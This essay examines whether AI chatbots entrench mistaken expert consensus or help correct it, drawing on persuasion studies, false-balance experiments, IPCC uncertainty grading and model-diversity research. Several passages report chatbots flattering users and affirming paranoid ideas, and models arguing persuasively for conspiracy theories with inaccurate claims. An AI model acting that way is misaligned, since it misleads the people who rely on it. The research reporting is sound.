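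*Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues, 2025) argues that models are less like intelligent agents than like earlier technologies that let people use information others had accumulated. If so, television and search engines are fair comparisons.

| | Network television in the 1960s | Search engines | Chatbots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of providers | Three | One dominant company | Several, which share many errors |
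| Visibility of sources | Viewers see who is speaking | Every result shows its website | Some answers have links, others none |
| Ease of finding dissent | Mostly requires another medium | Often further down the results | Requires one more question |
| Ability to argue back | A letter or telephone call | None | Immediate, but private |
| Speed of correction | The next broadcast | Days, once new pages rank well | Days with retrieval, otherwise the next model |

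Chatbots look more competitive than the networks were, but their advantage is smaller than one would expect from the number of companies. Earlier tests found that a large panel of models carries about as much information as two to three and a half independent sources. The three networks weren't independent either. Matthews explains that a channel gains little by being different when it has two rivals rather than dozens.

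Search engines are better than chatbots at showing where information comes from. According to the podcast *AI and the Future of Finding Information* (2026), a search for Thomas Jefferson returns 40,000 results to sort through, while a chatbot gives one authoritative answer. Columbia Journalism Review warns that a chatbot may reproduce a newspaper's words without proper citation, or combine real reporting with invented quotations. Readers who don't know that an answer is based on a single agency's web page can't allow for that agency's biases.

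Chatbots make dissent easier to find for readers who look for it. Anyone who asks for the best case against a treatment can have it in seconds, which no broadcaster or search engine could offer. But people also come across dissent by accident, and chatbots make this less likely because their answers contain a narrower range of claims than the pages a search returns.

The clearest improvement of chatbots over television is that users can argue back, but nobody else sees the argument. A patient who points out a chatbot's error may get an apology and a better answer, but the next patient will probably get the original answer. Social media has an advantage here because a specialist can correct a post where its other readers will see the correction, even though the next reply may be nonsense.

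Chatbot companies can quickly correct mistakes in future answers, but they don't ordinarily contact the people who received the wrong ones. Newspapers and television networks can issue a correction to roughly the same audience that saw the error. A shared broadcast could also make a change of mind unusually influential. Matthews notes that Walter Cronkite's turn against the Vietnam War mattered because so many Americans watched the same news, though such moments were rare.

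On most of these points, a chatbot is a better source for the public than the evening news of 1965. But the networks' mistakes shaped what voters believed about the war much more than they influenced which experiments scientists ran. Scientists do use search engines in their research, and this is where the loss of accidental discoveries counts most heavily against chatbots.

### Talking people out of conspiracy theories

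If chatbots correct far more errors than they entrench, slower revision of a few expert mistakes might be acceptable. The best-known evidence that chatbots can correct errors is Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024), *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*. Participants described a conspiracy theory they believed and why they believed it, then discussed it with a chatbot. Their belief fell by about 20% on average, and the effect was still there two months later. *Just the Facts* puts the effects at 0.79 and 1.15 standard deviations, which is unusually large for an attempt to change firm beliefs.

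Later work suggests that the chatbot persuaded people with facts. In *Just the Facts*, belief fell further when the chatbot argued from evidence than when it relied on rapport, storytelling or empathy. Boissin and colleagues (2025) found that the conversations reduced conspiracy beliefs even when participants thought they were talking to a human, so simple deference to a machine is an unlikely explanation. If people were weighing the evidence, the chatbot was giving them an alternative to deference, which critics of AI deference should welcome.

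In *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models*, Costello, Rabb and colleagues (2026) extended the method to theories that are still developing. These are a harder case than an old theory about the moon landing because, soon after an event, the evidence is incomplete and officials may be mistaken. A persuasive chatbot therefore has more opportunity to talk people out of something true.

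This evidence doesn't settle whether chatbots correct more errors than they entrench, because only the corrections are easy to count. Researchers can measure how many people give up a belief that experts already know to be false. But if a chatbot strengthens a belief that experts wrongly hold, researchers using the same method would record an improvement in accuracy. This harm may be small, but researchers can't detect it with experiments on conspiracy theories.

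### Would it work against a minority that is right?

Chatbots can also persuade people of false things. In *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026), researchers told GPT-4o to argue either for or against a conspiracy theory that participants were unsure about. It was about equally persuasive either way. Telling it to use only accurate information made it much less effective at promoting conspiracy theories, which suggests that the truth has some advantage when a model has to stick to facts.

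Models used to persuade people often make inaccurate claims. LSE's *Chatbots can influence political views, new study finds* (2025) describes experiments on British political issues in which arguments packed with information were the most persuasive, but the most persuasive arguments also tended to be the least accurate. A company that rewarded its model for changing people's minds could therefore make it less truthful.

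A chatbot that makes only true statements could still talk people out of a correct minority view. In 1985, it could have truthfully told one of Marshall's supporters that acid-reducing drugs healed many ulcers and that most people with the bacterium never got one. The supporter would have had few trials to cite in reply. A long-established view usually has more published facts on its side than a new one, even when it is wrong. With most popular conspiracy theories, the side with more facts is also right, so those experiments can't show whether a chatbot persuades people because it is right or because it has more facts to cite. A better test would have a chatbot use only true statements to argue people out of a true but little-known claim.

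The danger is smaller if the person knows the subject. Marshall had seen the bacteria and could have explained why the objections weren't conclusive. A funder or a student new to the field couldn't have, and dissenters need to persuade people like them.

### Flattery and arguments on request

A chatbot that agrees with whoever is talking to it does little to enforce a consensus. Scientific American's *AI Will Turn Our Lives into The Truman Show* predicts a future in which everyone inhabits a private digital world. In the most extreme cases, users have spent months feeding a chatbot paranoid ideas until it began to affirm them. Vox calls such cases rare but sees them as part of a common tendency for chatbots to drift toward a user's views during long conversations. Matthews names sycophancy as the main reason to doubt that chatbots bring people together.

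Operators can also choose which side a model argues for. In experiments around elections in the United States, Canada and Poland, conversations with chatbots influenced voters' attitudes and intentions (Nature Asia, *Chatbots may influence voting intentions*, 2025). The American study, described in Bailey and Torres's *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion* (2025), randomly assigned more than 2,000 people to a chatbot that favoured either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. About six minutes with the pro-Harris version moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points toward Harris.

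The economist Lionel Page (2026) thinks AI will weaken experts' authority. His *Power to the laypeople!* gives the example of Didier Raoult, a French scientist who promoted hydroxychloroquine as a remedy for COVID-19 and dismissed questions by citing his standing as a doctor and scientist. A layperson with a chatbot can question such a claim.

This seems to contradict Williams, but both could be right. A layperson who used a chatbot to check Raoult would mostly be comparing one expert with the rest of the profession, which would shift authority from the individual expert to the consensus. That is useful protection against someone like Raoult, but it would also count against someone like Marshall. If a chatbot had compared Marshall's claims with the textbooks of 1985, he would have looked much like Raoult.

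Flattery shows that deference is less uniform than some critics suppose, but it does little to help a field correct a mistaken consensus. A dissenter gains more from an able opponent than from an admirer, because objections show which experiment to run next. A chatbot's praise also doesn't necessarily carry over to its conversations with other people. It may tell an amateur that a theory is brilliant, then tell the editor who receives it that the theory contradicts everything known about the subject. Chatbots could therefore encourage a thousand people to believe that the textbooks are wrong without any of those people changing the textbooks.

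An AI that argues a side on request is more useful, because a researcher can ask it for the strongest objections to the accepted view before designing a study, although this only helps if the researcher wants to hear them.

### When AI overturns what experts believed

In 2026 AI models disproved two famous mathematical conjectures, which is strong evidence that they can do more than repeat what experts think.

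The unit distance problem asks how many pairs among *n* points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. A row of points spaced one unit apart gives *n* − 1 pairs, and a well-chosen grid gives somewhat more. In 1946 the mathematician Paul Erdős conjectured that no arrangement could do much better than a grid. An internal OpenAI model disproved the conjecture in May 2026, and nine outside mathematicians verified the proof, as The Decoder reported that month.

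The Jacobian conjecture concerns polynomial maps, rules that turn one list of numbers into another using only addition and multiplication. A map's Jacobian determinant measures how the map stretches space around each point. The conjecture held that if the determinant is the same nonzero number everywhere, a second polynomial map can always undo the first. By July 2026, a counterexample found with Anthropic's model Fable had shown that this is false in three or more dimensions. Mathematicians can check the counterexample by calculating the determinant to confirm that it is constant, then finding two different inputs with the same output, since no map can then recover the input. In *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), the mathematician Terence Tao noted that the counterexample was extremely quick to verify and highly unlikely to be found by brute force.

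Accepting these results did not depend on anyone's reputation. A mathematician who had believed either conjecture could check the argument and change their mind, whereas Marshall waited more than eleven years for an official panel to accept that bacteria cause ulcers. Mathematicians can even leave the checking to a computer. Springer Nature Research Communities' *The Twin LLM-Induced Problem* (2026) discusses AI proofs certified in Lean, a language in which software verifies every step, and raises the concern that they give people reliable knowledge they can use without anyone needing to understand it.

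Mathematics is also the easiest case because its experts label unproved claims as conjectures. Specialists already regarded both questions as open and would have honoured anyone who settled them. The models were also trying to solve the problems, not answering the public's questions about them. A chatbot can report the prevailing view to one person and help another disprove it, so these successes don't show that its ordinary answers encourage doubt.

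Medicine's closest equivalent to checking a proof is a randomized trial, which is slow and expensive. Suppose an AI proposes 200 challenges to accepted treatments and two of them are right. If they were proposed counterexamples in algebra, a computer could reject the 198 bad ones in an afternoon, but testing each in a trial as large as the one on peanuts would take 128,000 patients and perhaps five years. Someone has to decide which challenges to test, and that decision depends on what experts already find plausible.

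AI could make the choice of which ideas to test less dependent on reputation by first looking for evidence that is easy to gather. In 1985, for example, a program with access to hospital records could have checked whether ulcer patients who had taken antibiotics for another infection relapsed less often. The result wouldn't have proved anything, since such patients may differ from others in many ways, but it might have gotten a trial funded years earlier. An AI could also recalculate published results from the original data, or predict what trials will find and build a public record of correct predictions.

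Policy claims are harder to check than mathematical ones. A government can introduce a measure first in districts chosen by lottery and compare them with the rest, but people may behave differently once the measure applies everywhere. One counterexample disproves a mathematical conjecture, but when rent control fails in one city, economists argue about what was unusual about that city. Even a perfect experiment could only measure a policy's effects, and voters would still have to decide whether they want the policy.

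## How can an answer show minority views without false balance?

Few people who ask a chatbot about a disputed question will read the studies, so what they learn about the dispute depends on how the answer describes it. Leaving out the dissenters makes an open question look settled, but giving them equal space may create false balance, in which a fringe view appears to have the same standing as a well-supported one. Experiments suggest that readers can cope with both sides of a dispute if the answer also tells them where the weight of the evidence lies, though chatbots are not yet good at judging that weight.

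### What a fuller answer can contain

A developer can train or instruct a chatbot to add several things to its conclusion:

- How strong the consensus is and what it rests on. "Nearly all specialists accept this because of several large trials" is more informative than "experts say".
- The official position, kept apart from the evidence. In 2005 a chatbot could have told parents that American paediatricians advised against early peanuts, and that this advice rested on expert opinion alone.
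- The best-supported minority view, with the share of specialists who hold it if anyone has measured that.
- The finding that would change the answer. For ulcers in 1985, this was a trial in which patients took antibiotics and their ulcers stayed away.
- The range of reasonable answers, where the question depends on values or the evidence supports more than one reading.

The idea of giving a range of views comes from research on pluralistic alignment, which tries to build models that serve people who disagree with one another. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Taylor Sorensen and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes three kinds of pluralistic model. An "Overton" model puts all the reasonable answers in one reply. A steerable model answers from whichever perspective the user requests. A distributional model gives each answer as often as a given population would, so a view held by one person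 in ten appears in one reply in ten. The Overton model suits factual disputes best, because a reader who asks only once still learns of the minority view.

*Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that tests of an Overton model need two measures. Coverage is the share of defensible views that the answer includes. Validity is the share of the views in the answer that are defensible. Suppose specialists regard four views as defensible. An answer that gives only the leading view has 25% coverage and 100% validity. One that lists all four plus four crank theories has 100% coverage and 50% validity. Neither measure accounts for how widely each view is held, so an answer could score 100% on both and still give a view held by 2% of specialists as much space as the view of the other 98%.

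Existing tests mostly measure coverage of the public's opinions. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) describes a benchmark of 60 questions that sorts people's written opinions on each question into clusters. The members of each cluster rate how well an answer represents them, and the cluster counts as covered if their average rating is high enough. The score is the share of clusters covered. This works for questions about values, but on whether vaccines cause autism, a chatbot would gain points by making people who believe in a link feel represented.

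Covering several views is different from sounding neutral, and a cautious middle-ground answer may not represent anyone's view. *Coordinates of Capability* (2026) cites research by Poole-Dayan and colleagues in which models that covered more viewpoints tended to score lower on political neutrality.

### The UN climate panel's scale

Developers don't have to invent a way of grading evidence. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate research, has used a two-part scale for over a decade. Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues (2010), in *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report*, tell the panel's authors to judge two things separately:

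1. The evidence, which is limited, medium or robust depending on its type, amount, quality and consistency.
2. The agreement, which is low, medium or high.

The authors then combine the two into a level of confidence, from very low to very high, and write a "traceable account" of how they reached it. They may state a finding as plain fact if the evidence is overwhelming. They can also give a likelihood in words with fixed meanings, such as "likely" for a probability of at least 66%.

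Reporting the strength of the evidence separately from the level of expert agreement helps people spot entrenched errors. Official bodies largely agreed on the advice to withhold peanuts, but the evidence for it was limited. An answer that reported both would have shown a researcher that the question deserved a trial. A chatbot that reports only the consensus can't give this warning.

The guidance also warns authors that groups tend to converge on a view and become overconfident in it, and suggests that members write down their own assessments before any discussion. Banerjee's model of herding supports this precaution.

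IPCC authors vary in how often they follow the panel's uncertainty guidance. *Confidence levels and likelihood terms in IPCC reports* (Kause, Bruine de Bruin and colleagues, 2022) describes a 2018 survey in which about 81% of the physical scientists used the guidance always or very often, compared with about half of the engineers and social scientists, though only 16 physical scientists answered. The authors' confidence rose more with the strength of the evidence than with the level of agreement. When the evidence was robust but agreement was low, 14% declined to give any confidence level, compared with 3% when both were high. *Operationalising the IPCC uncertainty guidance for climate policy evaluation*, a preprint, objects that the grades often come from expert judgement rather than a process others could repeat. A chatbot that imitated the scale would have the same weakness.

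An answer could also lose the scale's main advantage by merging evidence and consensus into one rating. *Evaluating Evidence Grounding Under User Pressure in Instruction-Tuned Language Models* (2026) had models grade climate claims from "very high", for strong evidence and high consensus, down to "low", for inconclusive evidence and disagreement. None of these grades fits a claim that everyone accepts on little evidence.

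### How readers misread it

In a study across 24 countries, lay readers took the panel's likelihood terms to mean probabilities closer to 50% than the panel intended. They interpreted the terms more accurately when the numerical range appeared next to each one.

The word "unlikely" can also make readers think that experts disagree. Juanchich, Teigen and colleagues ran eight experiments with 4,150 people for *Negative verbal probabilities undermine communication of climate science*. In one, 481 British residents read a forecast that called an outcome either "unlikely" or "a small possibility". Both groups took their phrase to mean a probability of roughly 20%. But 48% of those who read "unlikely" thought the scientist was disagreeing with colleagues, compared with 22% of those who read "a small possibility". In another experiment, readers inferred more agreement from the range "10–33%" than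 from "unlikely".

A chatbot should therefore give numbers where it has them. Choosing between "unlikely" and "a small possibility" is harder, because the first directs attention to reasons why something won't happen, and the second to reasons why it might. Describing every minority view as "a small possibility" would give those views a slight advantage.

### The evidence on moderate drinking and the heart

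The question of whether moderate drinking is good for the heart is a useful test case because both the evidence and the official reviews conflict. For decades, studies that followed large groups of people found less heart disease among those who had about one drink a day than among those who had none. At the request of Congress, a committee of the US National Academies reviewed the evidence on eight health outcomes and gave no advice on drinking (Lowry, 2024, *New Report Reviews Evidence on Moderate Alcohol Consumption and Health Impacts*). According to This Week in Addiction Medicine (2025), the committee found that moderate drinkers had 18% fewer deaths from cardiovascular disease and a 16% lower risk of death from any cause, but that women who drank moderately had a 10% higher risk of breast cancer.

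These comparisons can make drinking look healthier than it is, because some non-drinkers gave up alcohol when they fell ill. Suppose 800 of 1,000 non-drinkers never drank, and 10% of them die during a study. The other 200 quit because of illness, and 20% of them die. The death rate for all non-drinkers is then 12%. If 10.5% of moderate drinkers die, their death rate is lower than that of non-drinkers overall but slightly higher than that of people who never drank. Live Well News' *Moderate drinking and mortality* (2026) describes a 2023 analysis of 107 studies and 4.8 million people, in which light drinkers' lower death rate disappeared once researchers accounted for flaws in the comparison. But that analysis covered deaths from all causes, so it can't settle what light drinking does to the heart.

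Genetic studies avoid part of the problem, because people inherit their genes before they can drink or fall ill. Some people carry a variant that makes alcohol unpleasant, so they tend to drink less all their lives. Michael Holmes and colleagues reported in the *BMJ* in 2014 that, among about 262,000 people, carriers had roughly 10% lower odds of coronary heart disease, including among light drinkers. If light drinking protected the heart, carriers who drank lightly should have had higher odds of heart disease. Iona Millwood and colleagues reported in *The Lancet* in 2019 that Chinese men whose genes inclined them to drink more had more strokes but no clear difference in heart attacks. But the variant might affect the heart in some way other than through drinking, and the method is poor at detecting a small benefit confined to light drinkers.

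Official advice adds to the confusion. The Biden administration commissioned a separate study of alcohol's harms. Its draft, published in January 2025, estimated that people who have more than seven drinks a week have a 1 in 1,000 risk of dying from alcohol. The national dietary guidelines of January 2026 advised Americans to drink less but dropped the old daily limits of two drinks for men and one for women. The guidelines did not feature the study's findings, which its researchers released independently (Ungar and Swenson, 2026, *A government-commissioned study found drinking risks. US guidelines didn't feature its findings*).

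### Four answers to the same question

A bare consensus answer could be very short:

> No. Doctors don't recommend drinking alcohol for your heart.

This is sound advice for someone who doesn't drink. But the reader can't tell from it whether light drinking harms the heart, does nothing, or may help a little at the cost of other risks. Someone who later sees the 18% figure may decide the chatbot was hiding something.

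A balanced list would mention the disagreement:

> Experts disagree. Some studies show that moderate drinkers have less heart disease, while others show no benefit. Some reviews suggest that light drinking may be good for you, while others say that no amount is safe.

Every sentence is true, but the reader can't decide between the two sides and may conclude that they are equally likely to be right. The last sentence also shifts from the heart to health in general, where cancer matters.

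A graded answer gives reasons and borrows the climate panel's terms:

> Light drinking probably doesn't help the heart enough to be a reason to drink. In many studies, people who have about one drink a day die less often from heart disease than people who don't drink. But the two groups differ in other ways that could explain the gap, and genetic studies have mostly found no protection. There is medium evidence but low agreement that light drinking helps, and robust evidence and high agreement that heavy drinking is harmful. US guidelines advise drinking less.

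The reader now knows why the older studies may mislead and which part of the answer is well supported. The National Academies' *Review of Evidence on Alcohol and Health* (2025) also finds strong evidence that heavy drinking is harmful. The other grades are judgements, and some specialists would call the evidence for a benefit limited.

A minority report would add a few more sentences:

> The best evidence for a benefit is a 2024 review for Congress, which found 18% fewer deaths from cardiovascular disease among moderate drinkers. Nobody seems to have measured how many specialists credit alcohol for this. A long trial that assigned people at random to drink lightly or not at all could settle whether alcohol is the cause. Even if the benefit is real, women who drink moderately have a higher risk of breast cancer.

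This addition gives a patient little beyond the warning about cancer, but it is more useful to a researcher because it identifies the missing experiment. It also shows why reporting the share of experts who hold a view is difficult, since nobody has polled them on most questions. When there is no poll, a chatbot should say that the share is unknown, because an invented percentage would be worse than none.

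### What experiments on false balance found

Reporting the share of experts who hold each view helps less if the answer also quotes both sides. Koehler (2016), in *Can Journalistic "False Balance" Distort Public Perception of Consensus in Expert Opinion?*, showed 393 Americans how a panel of economists had voted on one of four statements. Some participants also read one comment from an economist who agreed and one from an economist who disagreed. On issues with strong agreement, such as a carbon tax statement that 93% of the economists agreed with and 2% disagreed with, participants who read the comments thought the economists were less united than those who saw only the votes did, even though both groups could see the exact percentages. They were also less likely to think there was enough agreement to guide policy. On issues that divided the economists, the comments made little difference.

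A clear statement about the weight of the evidence can offset the effect of false balance. In three experiments on climate change by Imundo and Rapp, reading contrarian views lowered people's estimates of expert agreement, even when a consensus view appeared alongside. This effect disappeared when people then read a weight-of-evidence statement. Rapp said that when people hear about the consensus, "they take that up and they use it" (Northwestern University, 2022). *The influence of weight of evidence strategies* (2016) also found that weight-of-evidence reporting reduced the uncertainty that conflicting claims create.

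These results are compatible with Koehler's. Readers who see both sides and a statement of which has more support can be better informed than readers who see only the two sides, yet still underestimate expert agreement compared with readers who see only the number of experts on each side. An answer that reports a minority view should therefore describe the minority's evidence in proportion, avoid pairing one quotation from each side, and end by restating which side has more support.

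Telling people only how much experts agree can change what they believe. In *Highlighting consensus among medical scientists increases public support for vaccines*, a 2015 experiment, 163 people read messages about the medical consensus and a small control group of 43 did not. Those who read the messages estimated agreement among scientists at 90%, compared with 84% in the control group, and were less inclined to believe that vaccines cause autism. Such messages would presumably work just as well for a mistaken consensus, such as the acid theory of ulcers, so an answer that reports agreement also needs to report what the agreement is based on.

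### When AI advisers disagree

A chatbot could also show disagreement by presenting several AI advisers instead of one. Tsuchiya and Baba (*More Isn't Always Better*, 2026) tested this with 348 people, who predicted a person's income, whether a defendant would reoffend, or whether someone would want a second date. They gave an answer, saw advice from one, three or five AIs, and could then change their answer. Each AI was right 70% of the time.

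Three advisers were better than one on two of the three tasks. On the income task, for example, average accuracy rose from 70.6% to 73.7%. Five advisers were not significantly better than one on any task. When the five split four to one, people still gave better answers after seeing the advice, but a three-to-two split mostly confused them.

When one of the three AIs dissented, people kept their own answers more often, whether those answers were right or wrong. On the income task, people who started with the right answer kept it 21% of the time when all three AIs contradicted them, but 60% when one AI agreed with them. People who started with the wrong answer accepted the correct one 90% of the time when the panel was unanimous, but 46% when only two of the AIs supported it. Overall, people who had disagreed with the panel were no more accurate when it was split than when it was unanimous.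 Dissent therefore protects people who already know something about the question, as a researcher often does, but can lead others to reject good advice.

The advisers were simple statistical programs, which Tsuchiya and Baba chose to give varied predictions. GPT-4o wrote the explanations. Popular chatbots make many of the same errors as each other, so when a panel of them was wrong, it would probably be unanimous more often than these advisers were.

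### Can models tell how divided the experts are?

A graded answer helps only if the grade is roughly right. *Polistemics* (2026) tested models as sources of information on politics and elections. Their answers passed about 97% of checks for impartiality but only 36% of checks for epistemic calibration, which broadly means expressing as much certainty as the evidence justifies. Gürdal and Torul's models had a similar fault, giving confident answers where economists were split.

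More reasoning may not make a model's confidence more accurate. *Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration* (2025), which draws on reports by the climate panel and the WHO's cancer agency, concludes that too much reasoning makes that confidence less accurate.

A safer approach is for the chatbot to look up a grade that specialists have already published. The answer should give the grade's date and the body responsible for it, because published grades can be out of date or subject to political pressure. Climate science has thousands of these grades and medicine has many. On other subjects, the chatbot has to make its own estimate and should label it as one.

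### Length and lobbying

People may not read a longer answer. The bare answer about drinking has nine words, while the graded answer with its minority report has well over a hundred. Someone who skims might read "18% fewer deaths" and miss the rest. Tsuchiya and Baba found confusion when five advisers split three to two, which suggests that more information can make an answer less useful even to people who read it.

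A chatbot can shorten the answer by leaving the details for a follow-up question, but users who don't know about a dispute won't ask about it. A brief mention of the dispute in the first sentence, such as "Probably not, though researchers still disagree about light drinking," would let curious readers know there is more to find out.

Organised interests can also exploit minority reports. The day after the National Academies released their review, a trade group for beer distributors publicised it under the heading *New Congressionally-Funded Report Maintains Benefits of Moderate Drinking* (2024), and contrasted it with the WHO's position that no level of alcohol is safe. The group was describing a real review, so this wasn't deception, but an industry with money can spread a convenient finding widely across the sources that chatbots search.

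Industry money can also ruin the research that might settle a dispute. The NIH began a randomized trial of moderate drinking, planned for about 7,800 people, but closed it in 2018 after finding that officials had sought funding from alcohol companies. The doubts about the trial's independence were reasonable, but closing it left the question unanswered.

### Which minorities qualify?

Someone has to decide which minority views an answer includes. A minimum share of experts would be a poor test, because every discovery starts with a few people, and an organised group can collect signatures from people with degrees in other fields. It would be better to report the share where someone has measured it, and to decide what to include by looking at the evidence. A developer could require three things:

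1. People with relevant training hold the view and have responded to the main evidence against it.
2. At least two research groups, independent of each other and of any business that stands to gain, have published data that support it.
3. The view predicts something that researchers could test, and no good test has already contradicted it.

The claim that light drinking slightly protects the heart meets the conditions. Qualified researchers defend it, many separate studies found the association, and a randomized trial could test it. The genetic studies are evidence against it but can't rule out a small benefit. Support from beer distributors doesn't disqualify it, because the second condition concerns who produced the data, not who quotes them. The stronger claim that non-drinkers should start drinking for their health doesn't meet the conditions, since no trial has shown that starting helps.

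Marshall's theory would have met these conditions by 1985, because other groups had found the bacteria and a trial of antibiotics could test it. Duesberg was well qualified, but his claim failed the third condition by 2000 because antiretroviral drugs had worked.

The second condition can exclude a correct idea at first. In October 1982 only the group in Perth had linked the bacteria to ulcers, so a chatbot that followed these rules would have left out their idea until somebody else confirmed part of it. That took only about a year, but the researchers who did it had to learn about the bacteria from a source other than such a chatbot.

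## Which changes beyond the single answer would keep errors correctable?

A field can correct a mistake only if somebody learns of the neglected evidence and follows it up, however well a chatbot words its answers. Some proposed remedies change the models people can choose from, the records of what people and models wrote, or the institutions that test and revise accepted views. Labelling corrected and retracted texts takes few resources, and large models seem to use the labels well. Running several different kinds of models might help more, but it makes each model worse at first, and the experimental evidence comes from very small models.

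### Several unlike models

If several models learned from different texts, a mistake in one would be less likely to reach everyone, and each might preserve claims that the others had lost. Hodel and West (2025), in *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse*, tested the second idea. They divided a fixed amount of Wikipedia text equally among 1, 2, 4 or 16 copies of OPT-125m, the small model that Le also used. After training on its share, each copy wrote continuations of passages from that share. Hodel and West then pooled and shuffled this output and divided it equally among the copies as training text for the next round. They ran ten rounds and repeated the experiment with GPT-2. They measured perplexity, which is how badly the models predicted Wikipedia articles they hadn't seen.

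The single model did best at first, because it had learned from all the text, but then got worse quickly. It had the best average over the first three rounds with OPT-125m and over the first two with GPT-2. Over all ten rounds, the group of four models had the best average. The group of 16 started badly and improved as the rounds went on. When Hodel and West replaced 10% of the model-written text with original Wikipedia text in every round, the single model gained most, which narrowed the gap, but the best number of models hardly changed.

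They think the groups did better for two reasons. A model learns little from text it generated itself but more from the output of a model trained on different data, and once the training text has become poor, a model trained on a smaller share of it degrades less. The second reason doesn't depend on variety, but further tests suggested it can't explain the whole result. Adding more models of the same kind did not prevent the decline, while pairing OPT-125m with GPT-2 worked better than pairing two models from the same family.

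OPT-125m has 125 million adjustable numbers. Hodel and West estimate that today's leading models have trillions, roughly ten thousand times as many, and learn from about a million times as much text. When they tried a model nearly three times larger with more text, the single model declined faster and the best number of models rose from four to 16. This counts against the hope that size alone solves the problem, but the larger model was still far smaller than today's systems. The experiment therefore supports the mechanism but provides almost no evidence about how many models the world needs. It also scores models on their resemblance to Wikipedia, so a model that reproduced Wikipedia's mistakes would score well.

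### What extra models cannot supply

Large AI companies train on much the same web data, which may be why their models share so many errors. In *Monoculture Robust Learning*, Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold (2026) asked whether several models trained on one dataset can still avoid all failing on the same case. They proved results for models that give yes-or-no answers, and found that whether this is possible depends on why a single model fails.

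Some failures come from random choices made during training. Training more models with different random choices can help with these, and with a suitably stable method, the chance that every model fails shrinks exponentially as the number of models grows. Other failures come from gaps in the data, which training more models on the same data can't fill. Suppose one patient in 1,000 has a rare form of a disease. A dataset of 1,000 patients has a 37% chance of including no one with that form, in which case ten models trained on it would all have no examples to learn from. Cutting that chance to 1% takes about 4,600 patients, and cutting it to 0.1% about 6,900.

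When no more data is available, splitting it between two models can still be worthwhile, even though each is weaker than one model trained on all of it. Cohen and colleagues show that, in some settings, the guarantee against both models failing together is better than the guarantee against the single model failing.

Their guarantee for repeated training requires that a single model would probably get the case right, and their theory mostly assumes that the training examples have correct answers. A mistaken consensus violates both conditions. In 1985, ten models trained on separate parts of the medical literature would all have given acid as the cause of ulcers. Using models that differ from one another helps most against errors that arise by chance or through lost information. To detect an error that most of the literature shares, at least one model would need different evidence, such as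 hospital records.

### Teams of AI researchers

The philosophers Singer and Garzino Demo (2026), in *The Future of AI is Many, Not One*, draw on Zollman, Kitcher and others to argue that scientific breakthroughs will come from varied teams of AI systems, not from one superintelligent model. Some systems would pursue long shots while others checked results. Separate groups would work without seeing everything the others did, so that a cautious manager couldn't end a risky project early. Lasting disagreement causes delays and friction in human teams, but in AI teams it would mostly use more computing time.

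Asking one model to criticize its own answers is not enough, in their view, because it has the same gaps when it reviews an answer as when it writes one. Different instructions or more randomness add some variety, but models with different designs and training data are less likely to make the same mistakes.

If this worked, a neglected idea could survive even while most human researchers deferred to the consensus. But Singer and Garzino Demo argue for it without testing it, and one of their main examples is weak. They suggest that Palmer's 1954 study almost ended research on bacteria and ulcers, but Radomski and colleagues found that hardly anyone was writing about bacteria before it. AI teams also can't replace the trials that settle medical questions, so their ideas would still have to compete for funding.

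### Marking and archiving text

Marking AI output addresses the worry that models will learn from other models' writing. Since 2 August 2026, EU law has required developers to mark this output, including text, in a way that software can read. Systems already on the market had until 2 December, according to the European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*. Search Engine Journal reports that Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral, OpenAI and Anthropic signed this voluntary code's section on marking. Anthropic puts an invisible watermark in Claude's text worldwide and says it survives copying and light editing (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic starts marking all of Claude's output worldwide*).

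Outsiders still have trouble reading the marks. On the day of the December deadline, Byrne (2026) reported that large companies were struggling to let people check whether their tools had written a text (*Despite the EU AI Act's watermarking rule, AI firms struggle to recognise...*). Companies don't have to make their detection tools work together until 2 February 2027, according to Paul, Weiss' *EU finalises transparency rules for AI generated content*. Developers may also lose customers if they mark their text. OpenAI dropped an earlier watermarking plan after almost 30% of ChatGPT users in a company survey said they would use ChatGPT less if it added watermarks.

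Even a perfect watermark shows only whether AI wrote the text, so it misses claims that a person took from a chatbot and put in their own words. The law also exempts publishers from labelling AI-written text that a person has reviewed (Garina, 2026, *The EU's AI Transparency Code of Practice, Explained*). Watermarks and labels can therefore do more to help developers avoid model collapse than to stop a mistaken claim from circulating.

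Dated archives of human writing, such as Common Crawl's copies of the web from before ChatGPT, are a useful complement. They would also provide text for testing whether models drop minority claims that later prove right. But they preserve mistakes, including ones their authors have since corrected.

### Labels for corrected and retracted texts

Gracia (2026), in *Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data*, checked whether public training datasets contained official corrections. In a collection of EU law, 1,989 of the 2,082 corrected passages that Gracia could test still had the original error. For instance, the French text of one directive required firms to keep certain records for at least one year instead of the corrected two. A scientific collection contained about 12,200 retracted papers and did not mention the retraction for 79% of them.

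Gracia then showed five models the original and corrected versions of 59 passages and asked which one applied. They chose the corrected version 53% of the time, little better than chance. When each version included its date and a label identifying the correction, the four larger models chose correctly 99% to 100% of the time.

The models evidently lacked information and could use it once they had it. The labelled test was easy, though, because the labels nearly gave away the answer, and Gracia didn't test what labels would do in training data. An AI model also did almost all the reading and grading, and Gracia co-founded a company that develops the measuring tool.

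Thelwall (2026), in *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?*, found a similar gap. He gave three models without internet access the titles and abstracts of 161 prominent retracted papers, and each model labelled more than 80% of them as not retracted. The models wrongly labelled a paper as retracted only 28 times in 34,070. Having models check a public list of retractions before answering would fix much of this problem with little extra work.

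### When should a developer reopen an answer?

A developer could also choose events that trigger a mandatory review of an answer. After a retraction or a large new trial, for example, software could find the answers that depend on the older evidence and send them to specialists. This would shorten the time between a discovery and a change in what the AI tells the public.

Medicine already does something similar with "living guidelines", which panels revise as evidence arrives. In November 2020 the WHO advised against giving the antiviral drug remdesivir to hospital patients with COVID-19. In April 2022, after new trial data, it recommended the drug for people with milder illness who were at high risk of getting worse. AI developers disclose too little about changes to their models for outsiders to tell whether any has adopted a comparable rule.

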